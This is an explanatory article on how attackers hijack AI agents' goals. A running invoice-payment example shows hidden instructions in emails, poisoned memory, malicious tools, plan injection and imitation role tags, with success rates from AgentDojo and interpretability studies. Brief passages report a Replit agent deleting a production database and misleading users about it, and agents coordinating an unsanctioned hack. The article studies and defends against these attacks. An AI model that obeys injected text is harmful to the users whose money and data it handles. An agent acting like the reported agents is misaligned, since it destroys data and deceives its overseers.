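# Objective corruption in AI agents: how an attacker's goal replaces the user's, and how to tell when it has

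## What is an agent's working objective, and what does it mean to corrupt it?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model makes a plan, calls a tool such as an email client or a payment system, reads the result, and decides what to do next. Objective corruption occurs when something an outsider controls makes the agent plan for the outsider's goal instead of the user's. This may be text the agent reads, an entry in its stored memory, one of its tools, or the data and rewards used to train the model. Security researchers have written about parts of this problem under several names since early 2025, and they still disagree about how much outside influence counts as a takeover.

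Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, defines an agent as a system that perceives its environment, keeps state over many turns, carries out plans toward a goal, and changes its environment through tools or messages to other agents. The ability to change its environment makes an agent's security problem different from a chatbot's. When an outsider misleads a chatbot, it gives a bad answer, and the harm usually stops there unless a person acts on it. When an outsider misleads an agent, the bad decision becomes a tool call that changes the environment, and the agent then reads the changed environment and plans from it. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, trace this loop in a review of 66 studies and argue that a security assessment must cover the whole system, not only the model.

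### The agent loop

Suppose that a user owes 400 euros to Alice, a designer. The user has an assistant with access to a mailbox and a bank account, and types: pay Alice's invoice. Mallory (the name that cryptographers traditionally give to the malicious party in an example) wants the money. Leaving Mallory out of it for the moment, the assistant handles the request like this:

1. Request. The software puts together a prompt, which holds the operator's general rules for the agent, descriptions of the tools it may call, and the user's sentence.
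2. Plan. The model writes down, or simply starts on, a series of steps: find the invoice, read off the amount and the account number, make the transfer, report back.
3. Tool call. The model outputs a request in a fixed format, here a search of the mailbox for Alice's invoice. Ordinary software outside the model runs the search.
4. Result. The software adds the text of the email and its attachment to the prompt.
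5. Revised plan. The model reads the prompt again, now longer, and chooses the next step. If the mailbox holds two invoices from Alice, the next step might be to look through past payments and see which one is still open.

Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the model writes a message to the user instead of calling a tool. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works this way. InfoQ (2026) reports that a turn begins with an initial prompt whose instructions set general rules for the agent. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains that a turn can contain many rounds of model inference and tool calls before the closing message, and that the prompt for each new turn includes the messages and tool calls from earlier turns.

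A little notation makes the consequence plain. Let C(t) be the context, meaning all the text in front of the model at step t. Let A(t) be the action the model chooses and R(t) the result the tool returns. Then

C(t+1) = C(t) + A(t) + R(t)

where the plus sign means "with this text added at the end". The model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, do not change between steps. Whatever the agent still has of its task at step nine, it has because the words are still in C(9) and the model reads them again. The same holds for an email that came in at step two. If that email contains a sentence from Mallory, the sentence has a fresh chance to influence the plan at every later step. An agent with long-term memory, or one that keeps a to-do list in a file, can carry a goal from one session into another, but it too has to bring the note back into the context before the note can affect anything.

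An agent's goal is usually a piece of text. "Pay Alice" is in the sentence the user typed, and perhaps also in the agent's own plan, but not in a protected part of the model. The text alone doesn't determine the goal, though, because the context is full of sentences that look like instructions. Alice requests payment within fourteen days in her invoice, and she may ask in her email that the reader forward it to the accounts department. The model treats the user's sentence as the task and the fourteen days as a fact about the invoice because of dispositions it acquired in training: to act on the user's message, to treat the operator's rules as limits, and to take the contents of an email as information.

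This gives an attacker two kinds of target. Mallory can add text that the model will mistake for a goal, or she can tamper with the dispositions that pick out the goal. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat guide from a software security community, attributes the weakness to the lack of separation between data and instructions in agents.

### The task, the plan and the working objective

The user task is what the user has asked for, within the operator's rules. The plan is the series of steps the agent currently intends to take. The working objective is the goal that best explains the steps the agent is now choosing, even if that differs from the goal it was given or the goal it states. This definition does not require the model to want anything. An observer infers the working objective from the agent's actions, much as one infers a driver's destination from the turns they take.

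One way to infer an agent's working objective is to ask what it would do if circumstances changed. Suppose the bank rejects the transfer to Alice. An agent whose working objective is to pay her will check the account number, try again or tell the user. If the agent ignores the rejection and moves on to a transfer to somebody else, "pay Alice" no longer explains its behavior well.

In normal operation the task, the plan and the working objective agree, so there is little reason to distinguish them. But they can disagree in several ways, and how they disagree matters for deciding whether anyone has corrupted the objective.

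An agent can change its plan without changing its objective. If it can't find the invoice in the mailbox, for example, it might look in a shared folder, which still serves the user's objective. A monitor that flagged every change of plan would be useless, because the agent loop is designed to let the agent revise its plan.

An agent's objective can also change completely while its plan, if written in general terms, stays the same. "Find the invoice, make the transfer, report back" describes a payment to Mallory as well as it describes one to Alice. A closing message that Alice's invoice is paid doesn't settle whether the objective changed, because the same model writes that message and may also write it under Mallory's influence.

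An agent may also pursue two goals, for example by paying Alice her 400 euros and then sending another 400 to Mallory. The agent has completed the user's task and the user sees a correct confirmation, but no single goal explains both transfers.

A forged invoice is harder to classify. Suppose Mallory sends an invoice in Alice's name but with Mallory's account number, and the agent pays it. The goal of paying Alice still explains every step the agent took, and the agent would presumably have stopped if it had learned whose account it was. When an accounts clerk falls for the same trick, people say the fraudster deceived the clerk, not that the fraudster changed the clerk's goals. Now suppose hidden text in an email directs the agent to pay Alice and also send the balance to Mallory, and the agent does so. A false belief about Alice doesn't explain the second transfer. The user may lose the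 same amount in both cases, and whether both count as takeovers depends on which of the competing criteria one accepts.

### Four routes to Alice's money

Mallory could plant instructions in an email or attachment that the assistant will open while it looks for the invoice. She could get the assistant to store a false payment rule in its memory weeks before the user asks for a payment. She could offer, or take over, an invoicing tool whose description or behaviour steers the assistant toward her account. Or she could slip examples or ratings into the model's training so that it learns to favour her account whenever a particular trigger appears.

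| Channel | What Mallory must compromise | How long the effect lasts | Is her text visible when the agent acts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text the agent reads | One email, document or web page that the agent will open | Usually until the session ends | Yes, in the agent's context, though the user may never see it |
| Stored memory | An entry in the memory store, often by way of a text that the agent reads and saves | Across sessions, until somebody deletes the entry | Yes, once the agent retrieves it, but it may look like the agent's own note |
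| Tools | The tool's supplier, its server or an update | As long as the agent stays connected to the tool | Yes if the instruction is in the description or output; no if it is in the code |
| Training signal | Training data, preference labels or rewards | Until the developer retrains or replaces the model | No; at most a trigger appears |

The right-hand column matters for what an investigator can find afterwards. If an email redirected the agent, an investigator who reads the session's full context will find Mallory's words. After an attack on the training signal, the investigator may see only an ordinary request, an ordinary invoice and a payment that makes no sense.

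Chu similarly sorts attacks by time. Some take effect within one call to the model, some within one session, and some only across sessions, after a write to memory. A further class covers attacks whose payload is in the weights or training data, as well as gradual changes with no identifiable payload. Chu was the only person to classify the 116 surveyed papers, so the exact counts are somewhat uncertain, but the distinctions are sound and match what we would expect from the loop.

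Each row of the table is a place where an attacker can get in, and an attack that starts in one place can spread to another. In one of Chu's examples, a document that an agent retrieves in a routine web search corrupts the agent's long-term memory and influences an unrelated session weeks later. The attacker only has to control a single web page, the easiest requirement in the table to meet, but the attack lasts as long as a memory attack.

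A malicious tool corrupts an agent's objective only when the tool's description or output changes the agent's later choices. If the payment tool's code replaces Alice's account number with Mallory's after the agent has made a correct call, the user loses money but the agent's objective is unchanged.

### From "objective function corruption" to "goal hijack"

In machine learning, an objective function is a formula for the quantity that training increases or decreases. A deployed agent paying invoices doesn't usually compute any such quantity. It follows text, guided by dispositions it acquired in training. The older name for the problem comes from training, and it fits the agent loop a little awkwardly.

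In April 2025, *Securing Agentic AI* (Narajala and Narayan, 2025) listed nine threats to agents. The second, "Objective Function Corruption & Drift", means changing an agent's core goals or its reward mechanisms, possibly in secret. The paper lists four ways to do this: manipulating feedback, poisoning reward models, modifying the goal directly, and repeatedly introducing small biases over many sessions. In its example, a security agent receives doctored feedback that rewards speed over verification, and eventually begins to classify suspicious access as an acceptable gain in efficiency.

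Most of this assumes an agent that keeps learning from the reactions it gets. Narajala and Narayan classify misleading text in the agent's context as a separate threat, "Reasoning Path Hijacking", and false entries in memory as another. They rated objective corruption as medium in likelihood, critical in impact and hard to detect. These ratings are judgements, because they say the framework rests mainly on theoretical analysis, existing literature and consultation, including a review by a panel of seven specialists, rather than on extensive attacks against live systems. The April paper is good evidence that people had identified the danger, but it provides no evidence about how often it occurs.

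OWASP also began publishing guides to agent security in February 2025. The December 2025 version of its threat guide includes an entry called "Intent Breaking & Goal Manipulation", in which attackers use prompt injections, compromised data sources or malicious tools to alter an agent's planning. In one scenario, an attacker inserts sub-goals a few at a time, so that the plan drifts while still looking logical. In another, a tool output contains hidden instructions that the agent mistakes for part of its job. One scenario, in which an attacker interferes with the agent's mechanisms for improving itself, still involves learning, but the others work without changing the agent's weights.

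The name now most widely used dates from the same month. OWASP (2025) published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December, and the first entry is "Agent Goal Hijack". Resilient Cyber's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a newsletter article, quotes the definition, which describes attackers "manipulating an agent's objectives, task selection, or decision pathways" by means that include deceptive tool outputs and malicious files as well as prompts. OWASP (2025) still used the older name, "Agent Behavior Hijacking", in its press release a day later, and *Agentic Security*, a set of slides by a co-lead of the project (Sotiropoulos, 2026), uses both names side by side. "Goal" is the better word, because an attacker can change an agent's behaviour without changing its objective, for example by crashing it.

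Sotiropoulos explains the entry as an agent being steered "toward someone else's objectives" and illustrates it with a variant of EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. A user asks Copilot to summarise an email thread that includes an attacker's message with a hidden instruction. Copilot goes from summarising the thread to collecting earlier emails and attachments and sending them out of the organisation, without the victim having to click on anything. Under the April 2025 scheme, this would fit better under reasoning-path hijacking than objective-function corruption. The main focus of the idea had therefore moved from the reward to the context in eight months.

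The two vocabularies also divide the subject differently. Goal hijack is a result, while two other entries in the same top ten, "Memory & Context Poisoning" and "Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities", refer to ways an attacker might cause it. A single incident can therefore belong under two headings, and anyone who counts only those listed under goal hijack will miss some. Corrupted training data has no entry of its own in the top ten, but OWASP's separate list for language-model applications covers it as "Data and Model Poisoning".

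### Neighbouring problems

In jailbreaking, a user tries to get a model to break its own rules. If Mallory asked her own assistant to forge an invoice, it should refuse, but if it complied, it would still be pursuing its user's goal rather than an outsider's. Benchmarks reflect this difference. *StepGuard* (2026) uses AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent refuses openly malicious tasks such as fraud and harassment, and AgentDojo, in which the hostile text arrives through the data that the agent's tools handle. Baek and colleagues likewise left generic jailbreaks out of their review unless the attack exploited or affected something specific to agents, such as memory or tool use.

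OWASP draws the line less strictly. In one of its scenarios for goal manipulation, an attacker tells a chatbot to ignore its instructions and send unauthorised emails. When the attacker is also the user, as when a customer persuades a shop's refund agent to break the shop's rules, the victim is the operator, and the case is more like jailbreaking than like Mallory's.

An agent can also depart from its task with no attacker involved. Sotiropoulos recounts how a coding agent at Replit, a software company, made up a maintenance task, deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers about it. Its working objective no longer matched the user's task. OWASP's guide has a category for this, "Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors", but defines it inconsistently. The summary table describes strategies that develop without direct malicious input, while the longer description includes attackers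 who exploit prompt injection. Agents can also exceed their scope together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) recounts how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face that lasted several days.

These cases can look just like corruption to an investigator who sees only the tool calls. An unexplained transfer of 400 euros might result from Mallory's attack or from the agent's own confusion. To call it objective corruption, the investigator has to connect the change in the agent's behavior to something an outsider controlled.

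### AgentDojo and the attack success rate

Researchers rarely get to observe real attacks, so they simulate them. The AgentDojo environment, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *AgentDojo* (2024), is a set of simulated workplaces with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. It covers office work (email, calendar and files), banking, travel booking, and team chat on Slack. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports more than 900 available combinations of a user task with an attacker's task.

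Each episode pairs a user task with an attacker task. The user task might be to summarise unread emails and forward the summary to a team leader, while the attacker's task is to send calendar entries to an outside server. The environment inserts the attacker's text where untrusted material would normally appear, such as the body of an email, and the agent starts the user task. Afterwards, fixed code rather than a language model checks what happened in the simulated world, such as whether an email was sent or money was moved. The checks can also use the record of tool calls, as *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) explains in its account of tests on 13 models.

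The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the check finds that the attacker's objective came about. If Mallory's transfer goes through in 50 episodes out of 1,000, the rate is 5 per cent. A low rate may only mean that the agent is unable to make a transfer, so AgentDojo can give the agent the attacker's task openly, as a user task, to test whether it can do it. Researchers also record how often the agent completes the user task, because an agent that refuses to use the mailbox never pays Mallory but doesn't pay Alice either. If the agent pays both, the episode counts as a successful attack and a completed user task.

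The check shows what happened to the money but not why the agent moved it, so a successful attack may not mean that the working objective was taken over. The rate also depends on the channel tested. AgentDojo's injected text reaches the agent during the task, and Chu found no benchmark among those surveyed that tests attacks lasting across sessions or attacks lodged in a model's weights. A low score on AgentDojo is therefore reassuring about the top row of the table, but it provides very little evidence about an assistant that stored Mallory's payment rule last month.

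## Why does an agent obey text that it was only meant to read?

The way Mallory's text reaches the model helps explain why an agent sends her the money. Software turns the whole context into one long sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model has no separate input for material that it should read but not obey.

### Role tags

To mark where each piece of text came from, the software places role tags around it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, describe five roles, each with its own degree of authority. In the invoice example they would look like this:

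| Role | What it contains | Intended authority |
|---|---|---|
| System | The operator's rules, such as a payment limit | Outranks the user |
| User | The request to pay Alice's invoice | The model should follow it within the operator's rules |
| Reasoning | The model's notes on what to do next | The model should trust it and act on its conclusions |
| Assistant | The model's messages to the user | The model should treat it as its own earlier output |
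| Tool | The text of the email and the invoice | Information for the task, never a command |

Developers train models to respect this ranking, which researchers call the instruction hierarchy. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a remedy for a weakness of early models, which had learned to follow instructions but not to choose among them. Under the hierarchy, if a tool output contains an instruction that conflicts with what the user wants, the model should do what the user wants.

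The tags would be useless if Mallory could type one into her email. Software therefore writes them with special tokens, which users and tools can't produce. If the same characters appear in an email, the software turns them into several ordinary tokens. The model could work out the source of any sentence by finding the last special token before it and reading the role name beside that token. Edelman and colleagues point out that a transformer (the kind of neural network behind language models) with only two layers could do this. Mallory can't remove the tool tag around her sentence, so her attack works only if the model gives something else more weight than the tag.

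### The role-confusion account

Ye and colleagues argue that models infer the source of a text mainly from how it sounds. If Mallory's sentence sounds like something a user would type, the model represents it as the user's and gives it the user's authority. They call this role confusion. Alternatively, the model might identify the source correctly and obey anyway. Mallory gets her money in both cases, so the agent's behaviour can't show which explanation is right. Ye and colleagues therefore examined the model's internal states.

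A model computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token at each of its layers. A probe is a simple classifier trained to estimate some property of the text from the hidden state. Ordinary conversations would make poor training data for a role probe because the user's text has both a user tag and the wording of a user, and the probe could learn to recognise either.

The researchers got around this by taking passages of ordinary web text and putting each passage inside each of the five tags in turn. The passage with the user tag was word for word the same as the passage with the tool tag, so its wording couldn't give the role away. They also added filler text to stop the probe from relying on position. Any difference that remained in the hidden states had to come from the tag. For a token t with hidden state h(t), the probe then gives a probability for each role, for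 example

Userness(t) = P(user | h(t))

They first tried the probe on a conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. With the correct tags, the probe rated the model's reasoning as 85 per cent likely to be reasoning, on average. This fell only to 83 per cent when they removed every tag. When they wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, it was 85 per cent again, and the Userness of the reasoning was only 2 per cent. The probe had learned only the effect of tags, yet it responded to wording, so wording and tags must affect the hidden state in much the same way. In this test, wording had the larger effect.

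Mallory's email corresponds to a slightly different test, in which text written in a user's style is placed inside tool tags. Ye and colleagues ran this test on four open models, using the users' messages from 200 real conversations. Average Userness was between 84 and nearly 100 per cent with the correct user tags, and still 76 to 88 per cent with tool tags. Under tool tags, the probability that the text was tool output never exceeded 20 per cent.

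A probe of this kind measures the hidden state only along particular directions. The result shows that the tag has little effect along those directions, but the model may still encode the tag along others. The measurements therefore don't establish the paper's claim that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space".

### Does confusion predict a hijacking?

If role confusion causes hijackings, attacks with higher Userness should succeed more often. To test this, Ye and colleagues asked an agent running on gpt-oss-20b to summarise a web page. The agent's workspace held a file of simulated credentials, and the page contained a command to send that file to an outside server. They kept the command fixed and varied the text around it, using 212 templates. Some attributed the command to the user, some to a tool, and others gave no source. They measured Userness over the words of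 the command alone and sampled 1,000 attempts. The agent tried to send the file 2 per cent of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70 per cent of the time in the group with the highest.

Falsely attributing text to the user might make an attack more effective for some other reason, and raise Userness only as a side effect. Templates that did this made up 24 per cent of the total but all of the top 5 per cent by Userness. Ye and colleagues therefore fitted a regression that included the declared source as a separate variable. Userness still predicted success, with a coefficient of 6.0 on the log-odds scale. On that estimate, a rise of ten percentage points in Userness multiplies the odds of a successful attack by about 1.8.

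This is good evidence of a link, though it comes from one model and one command. It is only indirect evidence about style, because the templates varied the command's claimed source, not how it was written. A related attack, in which outside text imitates the model's own reasoning, gives more direct evidence. Its success rate fell from 61 to 10 per cent when the researchers had the same argument rewritten in plainer prose.

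### Tracing the cause inside the model

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To learn whether a hidden state affects behaviour, a researcher has to change it and see what happens. Activation patching is a way of doing so. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, the donor, and saves the hidden state at a chosen layer and token. Then the researcher runs the model on a second prompt, the recipient, overwrites its hidden state at the same place with the saved one, and lets the model continue. If the model now does what it would have done on the donor prompt, something in that state at that layer can steer the decision. (One can also test influence from outside, by removing a passage from the context and rerunning the agent, but that gives no information about where in the model the decision changes.)

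In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) used patching to study indirect prompt injection. They first trained a probe on prompts that contained a command, such as one to add 24 and 76. The user either asked the model to execute the command or presented it as part of a note to summarise. In half of the prompts, they put the command in quotation marks. In the hardest test, they reversed the link between quotation marks and the command's role after training, so that a probe relying on punctuation would fail.

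They scored the probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen instruction above a randomly chosen piece of data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. In the hardest test, the probe reached 0.924 on Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.918 on Llama-3.1-8B, while a classifier that used only surface features such as length and punctuation scored 0.508. The models evidently computed whether the command was an instruction to follow or data to read.

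Next they subtracted the average hidden state for data from the average for instructions and scaled the result to length one. This gave them a "role direction", d. They could then patch only the part of the hidden state that lies along d:

h′ = h + d (d · (h_donor − h))

Here h is the recipient's state and h′ is the patched state. As a control, they patched everything except that part. The test used 100 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one user asked about the weather and the other asked for a sum, and the model had to name the right tool. The table gives the share of pairs in which the patch switched the tool chosen by Qwen-2.5-7B, which has 28 layers.

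| Layer | Whole state | Role direction only | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 100% | 82% | 4% |
| 20 | 100% | 96% | 6% |
| 22 | 100% | 98% | 7% |

In an easier version of the probe test, a probe could read role perfectly by layer 4, well before the layers at which a patch along the role direction could change the model's choice. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) reports a similar order in Qwen3-4B, a newer model. A probe could detect an attack in the early layers, but edits before layer 19 rarely changed whether the model complied. Those attacks came in queries to a customer-service assistant, so the result supports the finding about depth but doesn't test text that an agent reads through a tool.

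Both prompts in each pair used for patching are genuine user requests, so if the direction measured only role, they should have roughly the same value along it, and swapping those values should have little effect. The swap switched nearly every choice, which suggests that in the later layers the direction also carries information about which tool to call. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the test measures sensitivity to the direction and does not compare prompts that differ only in role.

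They also patched real attack runs. From AgentDojo's Slack environment, they took pairs of runs with the same user task and the same framing of the tool output, where the agent obeyed the attacker in one run (hijacked) and ignored the attacker in the other (resisted). They copied the hidden state of the last token before the agent's next action from one run into the other. At layer 20, patching hijacked states into resisted runs raised the attack success rate to 65.4 per cent, and the reverse swap lowered the rate in hijacked runs to 15.2 per cent. Control patches into the resisted runs, including random states and patches at another position, gave rates of 5.6 to 7.5 per cent. The hidden state at this layer therefore strongly affects whether the agent obeys. But swapping the whole state copies everything in it, perhaps including an action the model has already partly chosen.

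In a further experiment, Yu and colleagues used no donor and instead reduced the part of the model's state that lay along a fixed direction. Using the role direction lowered attack success on Slack from 34.6 to 33.8 per cent, about the same as using a random direction. Using a direction derived by comparing hijacked with resisted Slack runs lowered attack success to 21.2 per cent. The model could distinguish instructions from data, but changing its state along the direction for that distinction did almost nothing to stop the attacks.

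Longer runs also caused problems for single-token edits. In runs of three or more steps, attacks succeeded 38.6 per cent of the time after such an edit at layer 20 and 84.1 per cent after one at layer 24. At layer 24, editing the whole span of the tool output worked much better than editing one token. This fits the agent loop, in which the attacker's text stays in the context and the model can draw on it again through tokens that the edit didn't touch.

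All of this evidence comes from small open models. Yu and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen-2.5-7B, and their largest model had about 15 billion parameters. The model families date from 2024 and are well behind those used in current agents. Most of the attacks were non-adaptive, meaning that the attacker did not try to get around the edit. The edit gave no protection in a test of adaptive attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, which succeeded 26.3 per cent of the time without it and 27.4 per cent of the time with it.

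### Do the two studies agree?

In Yu's study the model can distinguish instructions from data, while in Ye's study it treats tool output as if a user had written it. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the two teams define "role" differently. Ye and colleagues define a text's role by the tag around it, while Yu and colleagues define it by whether the user's request makes a command something to carry out or something to process. In Yu's main probe test, every command was inside a user message, so the tag never varied and never conflicted with the wording. The model could identify the command's role by understanding a sentence that introduced it as a note to summarise.

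The teams also measured different tokens. Ye and colleagues measured those of the injected text, while Yu and colleagues mostly measured the last token before the model acts, after it has read the whole prompt. A model might well represent Mallory's sentence as a user's while reading it, and still have the information that it came from an email when choosing the next action.

Researchers still disagree about what causes the hijacking. According to Ye, a model that represented the text's role correctly would resist. Yu's edits along the role direction did not produce resistance, though that direction captures a different notion of role from Ye's. Neither team edited Userness itself and counted the attacks that still succeeded, so the 2-to-70 per cent result is still a strong correlation with a plausible causal explanation.

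Edelman and colleagues offer a convincing explanation of why style would outweigh the tag. In ordinary training data, text in user tags nearly always sounds like a user, and text in tool tags nearly always looks like tool output. A model can judge roles equally well from style, tags or a mixture of the two, so nothing in its training forces it to rely on the tags, the only cue that attackers can't forge.

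They tested this on a two-layer model trained on artificial conversations. After ordinary training it relied on content, and text in a user's style fooled it. Further training taught it to resist such text, but it then relied on anything that looked like a tag, real or imitation. Training a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, against misleading content likewise gave it little protection against imitation tags, and training against imitation tags gave it none against misleading content. Training a model not to rely on one cue may therefore make it vulnerable through another, which is one argument for designs in which the planning component never reads untrusted text.

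In the same paper, Edelman and colleagues found that style does not always determine which role a model assigns to text. They asked recent models which role had sent a snippet of conversation. Misleading content hardly ever fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but imitation tags did. GPT-5.4 went wrong more often on misleading content. Models evidently differ in the cues they use, and an attack that forges both kinds of cue works on nearly all of them. In AgentDojo's workspace tasks, Claude Opus 5 carried out the attacker's tasks 28.6 per cent of the time when the user openly asked for them and 29.7 per cent when they came through a tool result that imitated the user. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 49.8 and 47.8 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5 showed the largest gap, at 65.5 and 43.2 per cent. The researchers let the attacker insert any characters into the tool result, and a product that filters them would do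 better. Even so, role confusion clearly affects large, recent models too.

But it doesn't explain every attack. The forged invoice in Alice's name doesn't imitate any role. The assistant can correctly classify it as tool output, use it as information, and still pay Mallory.

### Recognising an injection and obeying it anyway

Researchers were looking for signs of injection in hidden states before either study. TaskTracker (Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's activations (the numbers in its hidden states) before and after it reads outside content, and uses the shift to detect when the model has drifted from its task. Most of this early work dealt with single exchanges. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to agents that work over many steps.

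The researchers trained probes to predict whether the latest tool result contained an attack, whether or not the agent obeyed it. They tested eight open models, ranging from 2 billion parameters to 2.8 trillion (Kimi-K3). On attacks, task environments and agent instructions absent from the probes' training data, the best layer in each model gave an AUROC between 0.934 and 0.979. When the researchers rewrote attacks until they worked against Qwen3-8B, the probe's AUROC was still 0.999.

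Dong and colleagues call this the knowledge–action gap. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) cite the study's finding that Qwen3-8B explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action in 47 per cent of the 634 turns where the probe had correctly flagged an injection. It seems possible to close at least part of the gap. When Dong and colleagues used the probe to trigger a short warning at the start of the model's reasoning, attack success against the same model on difficult AgentDojo tasks fell from 47.2 to 2.9 per cent.

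Gupta and Tembey also come close to replicating Ye's result on two models from 2026, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. It is not a strict replication because their role probe measured how far injected text resembled system text rather than user text. They compared 2,000 attacks on each model with 1,000 harmless prompts. On Qwen, the probe separated successful attacks from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.822, compared with 0.631 for failed attacks. On Gemma, the figures were 0.802 and 0.757. Role confusion predicts that successful attacks will be easier to separate from harmless prompts than failed ones. However, the two groups of attacks may also differ in wording or length, and Gupta and Tembey cite other work in which probes had learned to rely on such differences.

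PIShield, a detector trained to recognise injections, showed the opposite pattern. On Qwen, it scored 0.898 for failed attacks but only 0.637 for successful ones. Gupta and Tembey suggest that the model can easily recognise a blatant injection and so refuse it, while a subtler one leaves a weaker trace and influences the response more. If so, a monitor that relies on recognition could perform worst on the attacks that redirect the agent.

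## What forms does the change of plan take?

An injected sentence can make an agent abandon its plan or change a single digit in it. With each step written as a tool and its arguments, the plan for paying Alice looks like this:

search_mail("Alice invoice") → open(invoice) → transfer(Alice's account, 400) → report("paid")

Mallory can turn this plan to her advantage in at least five ways.

The attacker can replace the user's task entirely. The agent moves the user's savings to her account and never opens the invoice. Every step in the plan is new, except perhaps the closing report.

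The attacker can add a second task alongside the user's. For example, an agent asked to pay Alice pays her and then makes another transfer, to Mallory. The plan still contains all the original steps and the agent completes the user's task, so the user may not notice the extra transfer until the next bank statement.

Mallory can change an argument of an action that the user authorised. Her email tells the agent to use a different account, and the agent makes one transfer of 400 euros, to Mallory instead of Alice. The plan still has the same steps in the same order.

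Mallory can shift the agent's priorities gradually. Suppose the user wants invoices paid at the lowest fee, and Mallory runs an expensive express payment service. The agent reads page after page about the importance of speed, until it picks her service. Alice still gets her 400 euros, so most of the user's task remains, but the agent now chooses how to pay her by speed instead of by fee.

The attacker can instead supply false evidence, as with the forged invoice. The agent's goal and steps stay the same, but it has the wrong account number for Alice.

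A changed argument and false evidence can lead to the same tool call, a transfer of 400 euros to Mallory's account. The difference is that an agent following Mallory's instruction might pay her even if it knew the account was hers.

### New actions and altered arguments

Programmers distinguish control flow, meaning which operations run and in what order, from data flow, meaning which values go into them. The same distinction works for an agent's plan. If f is a tool and x its arguments, a plan is a list

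P = [f₁(x₁), f₂(x₂), …, fₙ(xₙ)]

A control-flow change adds, removes, replaces or reorders the tools f. A data-flow change alters only the arguments x. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction in its classification of prompt injections, calling the two types "tool-selection manipulation" and "content-only manipulation". It also treats the agent's final reply as an action, so an attack that makes the agent report an invoice total of $50 instead of $500 is a data-flow change. It classifies an attack that changes both tools and arguments as tool-selection manipulation.

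Added and replaced tasks usually change the control flow. Changed arguments and false evidence change the data flow. Shifted priorities can change either, depending on whether Mallory's express service is a separate tool or an option in the bank's transfer form.

The distinction matters because limiting an agent's tools can stop some control-flow changes but not data-flow changes. An assistant that pays invoices doesn't need a tool that changes the bank password, so the operator can remove that tool and block any attack that depends on it. But the operator can't remove the transfer tool without making the assistant useless, and Mallory needs only that tool to redirect Alice's payment. A second transfer also uses the same tool as the first, so to prevent that control-flow change the operator would have to limit the number of transfers as well. Checking the names and order of the tool calls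 also misses data-flow changes. As Chang and colleagues point out, an expected payment call can still send money to the wrong account.

Sometimes the attacker doesn't need the model to call a tool. In one of the six real cases that Chang and colleagues classify, a user asks a command-line assistant about one customer in a spreadsheet. An instruction in a cell causes the model to include data from other rows in its reply, encoded as a control sequence. The macOS Terminal program interprets the sequence and sends the data out in a network request. A list of permitted tools would not have prevented this, because the model only writes text.

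The classification separately records whether the attacker intends the user's task to succeed. In one attack on an agent connected to the code-hosting site GitHub, a user asks the agent to fix a reported software issue, and the text of the issue leads the agent to also fetch information from private repositories and publish it. The attack is designed to leave the fix intact, so checking that the issue was fixed would not expose it. The hardest attacks to catch alter only content and still leave the task complete. For example, a user asks the agent to email Alice a confirmation, and Mallory, the attacker, has her own address added as a second recipient. The agent still calls the right tools in the right order, and Alice gets her confirmation.

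### Writing a step into the plan

An agent is more likely to keep an added step in its plan if the step looks like part of the user's task. *Context manipulation attacks* (Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Agent-E, a web-browsing agent in which one model plans and another operates the browser. The planner breaks the user's request into sub-tasks and, after each one, rereads the stored plan to decide what comes next. The researchers added their own step to the stored plan, an attack they call plan injection. In principle, such a step can add a task, replace the user's task, or distort how the agent carries it out. Some of the test steps added a task, such as recommending an app or sending out the user's address. Others distorted the task by dictating the answer to the user's question.

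Each kind of attack had 15 test cases, and each case was run five times. When the inserted step was about the same subject as the user's request, the agent gave the attacker's answer in 94.7 per cent of runs with opinion questions and 18.7 per cent of runs with factual questions. When the inserted step was a blunt instruction unrelated to the request, the rates were 70.7 per cent for opinion questions and zero for factual ones.

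Patlan and colleagues attribute the gap to how much the subject limits the possible answers. The agent can find evidence against a planned step that names the United States as the most populous country. It has no comparable evidence against a step that names a particular gadget as the most influential tech product ever made, and it accepted even absurd nominations. The explanation is plausible, but there were only 15 cases of each type, so the questions may have differed in other ways too. If the explanation is right, an assistant should be easier to mislead about which designer to hire than about how much Alice is owed, provided it can check the amount against a contract.

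It was harder to make the agent send out private data. An unrelated step never worked, and a step on the same subject worked 35.6 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 53.3 per cent when the researchers added an intermediate step that gave the agent a reason to handle the data. In their example, a user wants a recipe, and the altered plan has the agent look for nearby restaurants that serve the dish, which requires the user's address, and then pass the address on. Each step follows sensibly from the one before, and only the last one harms the user.

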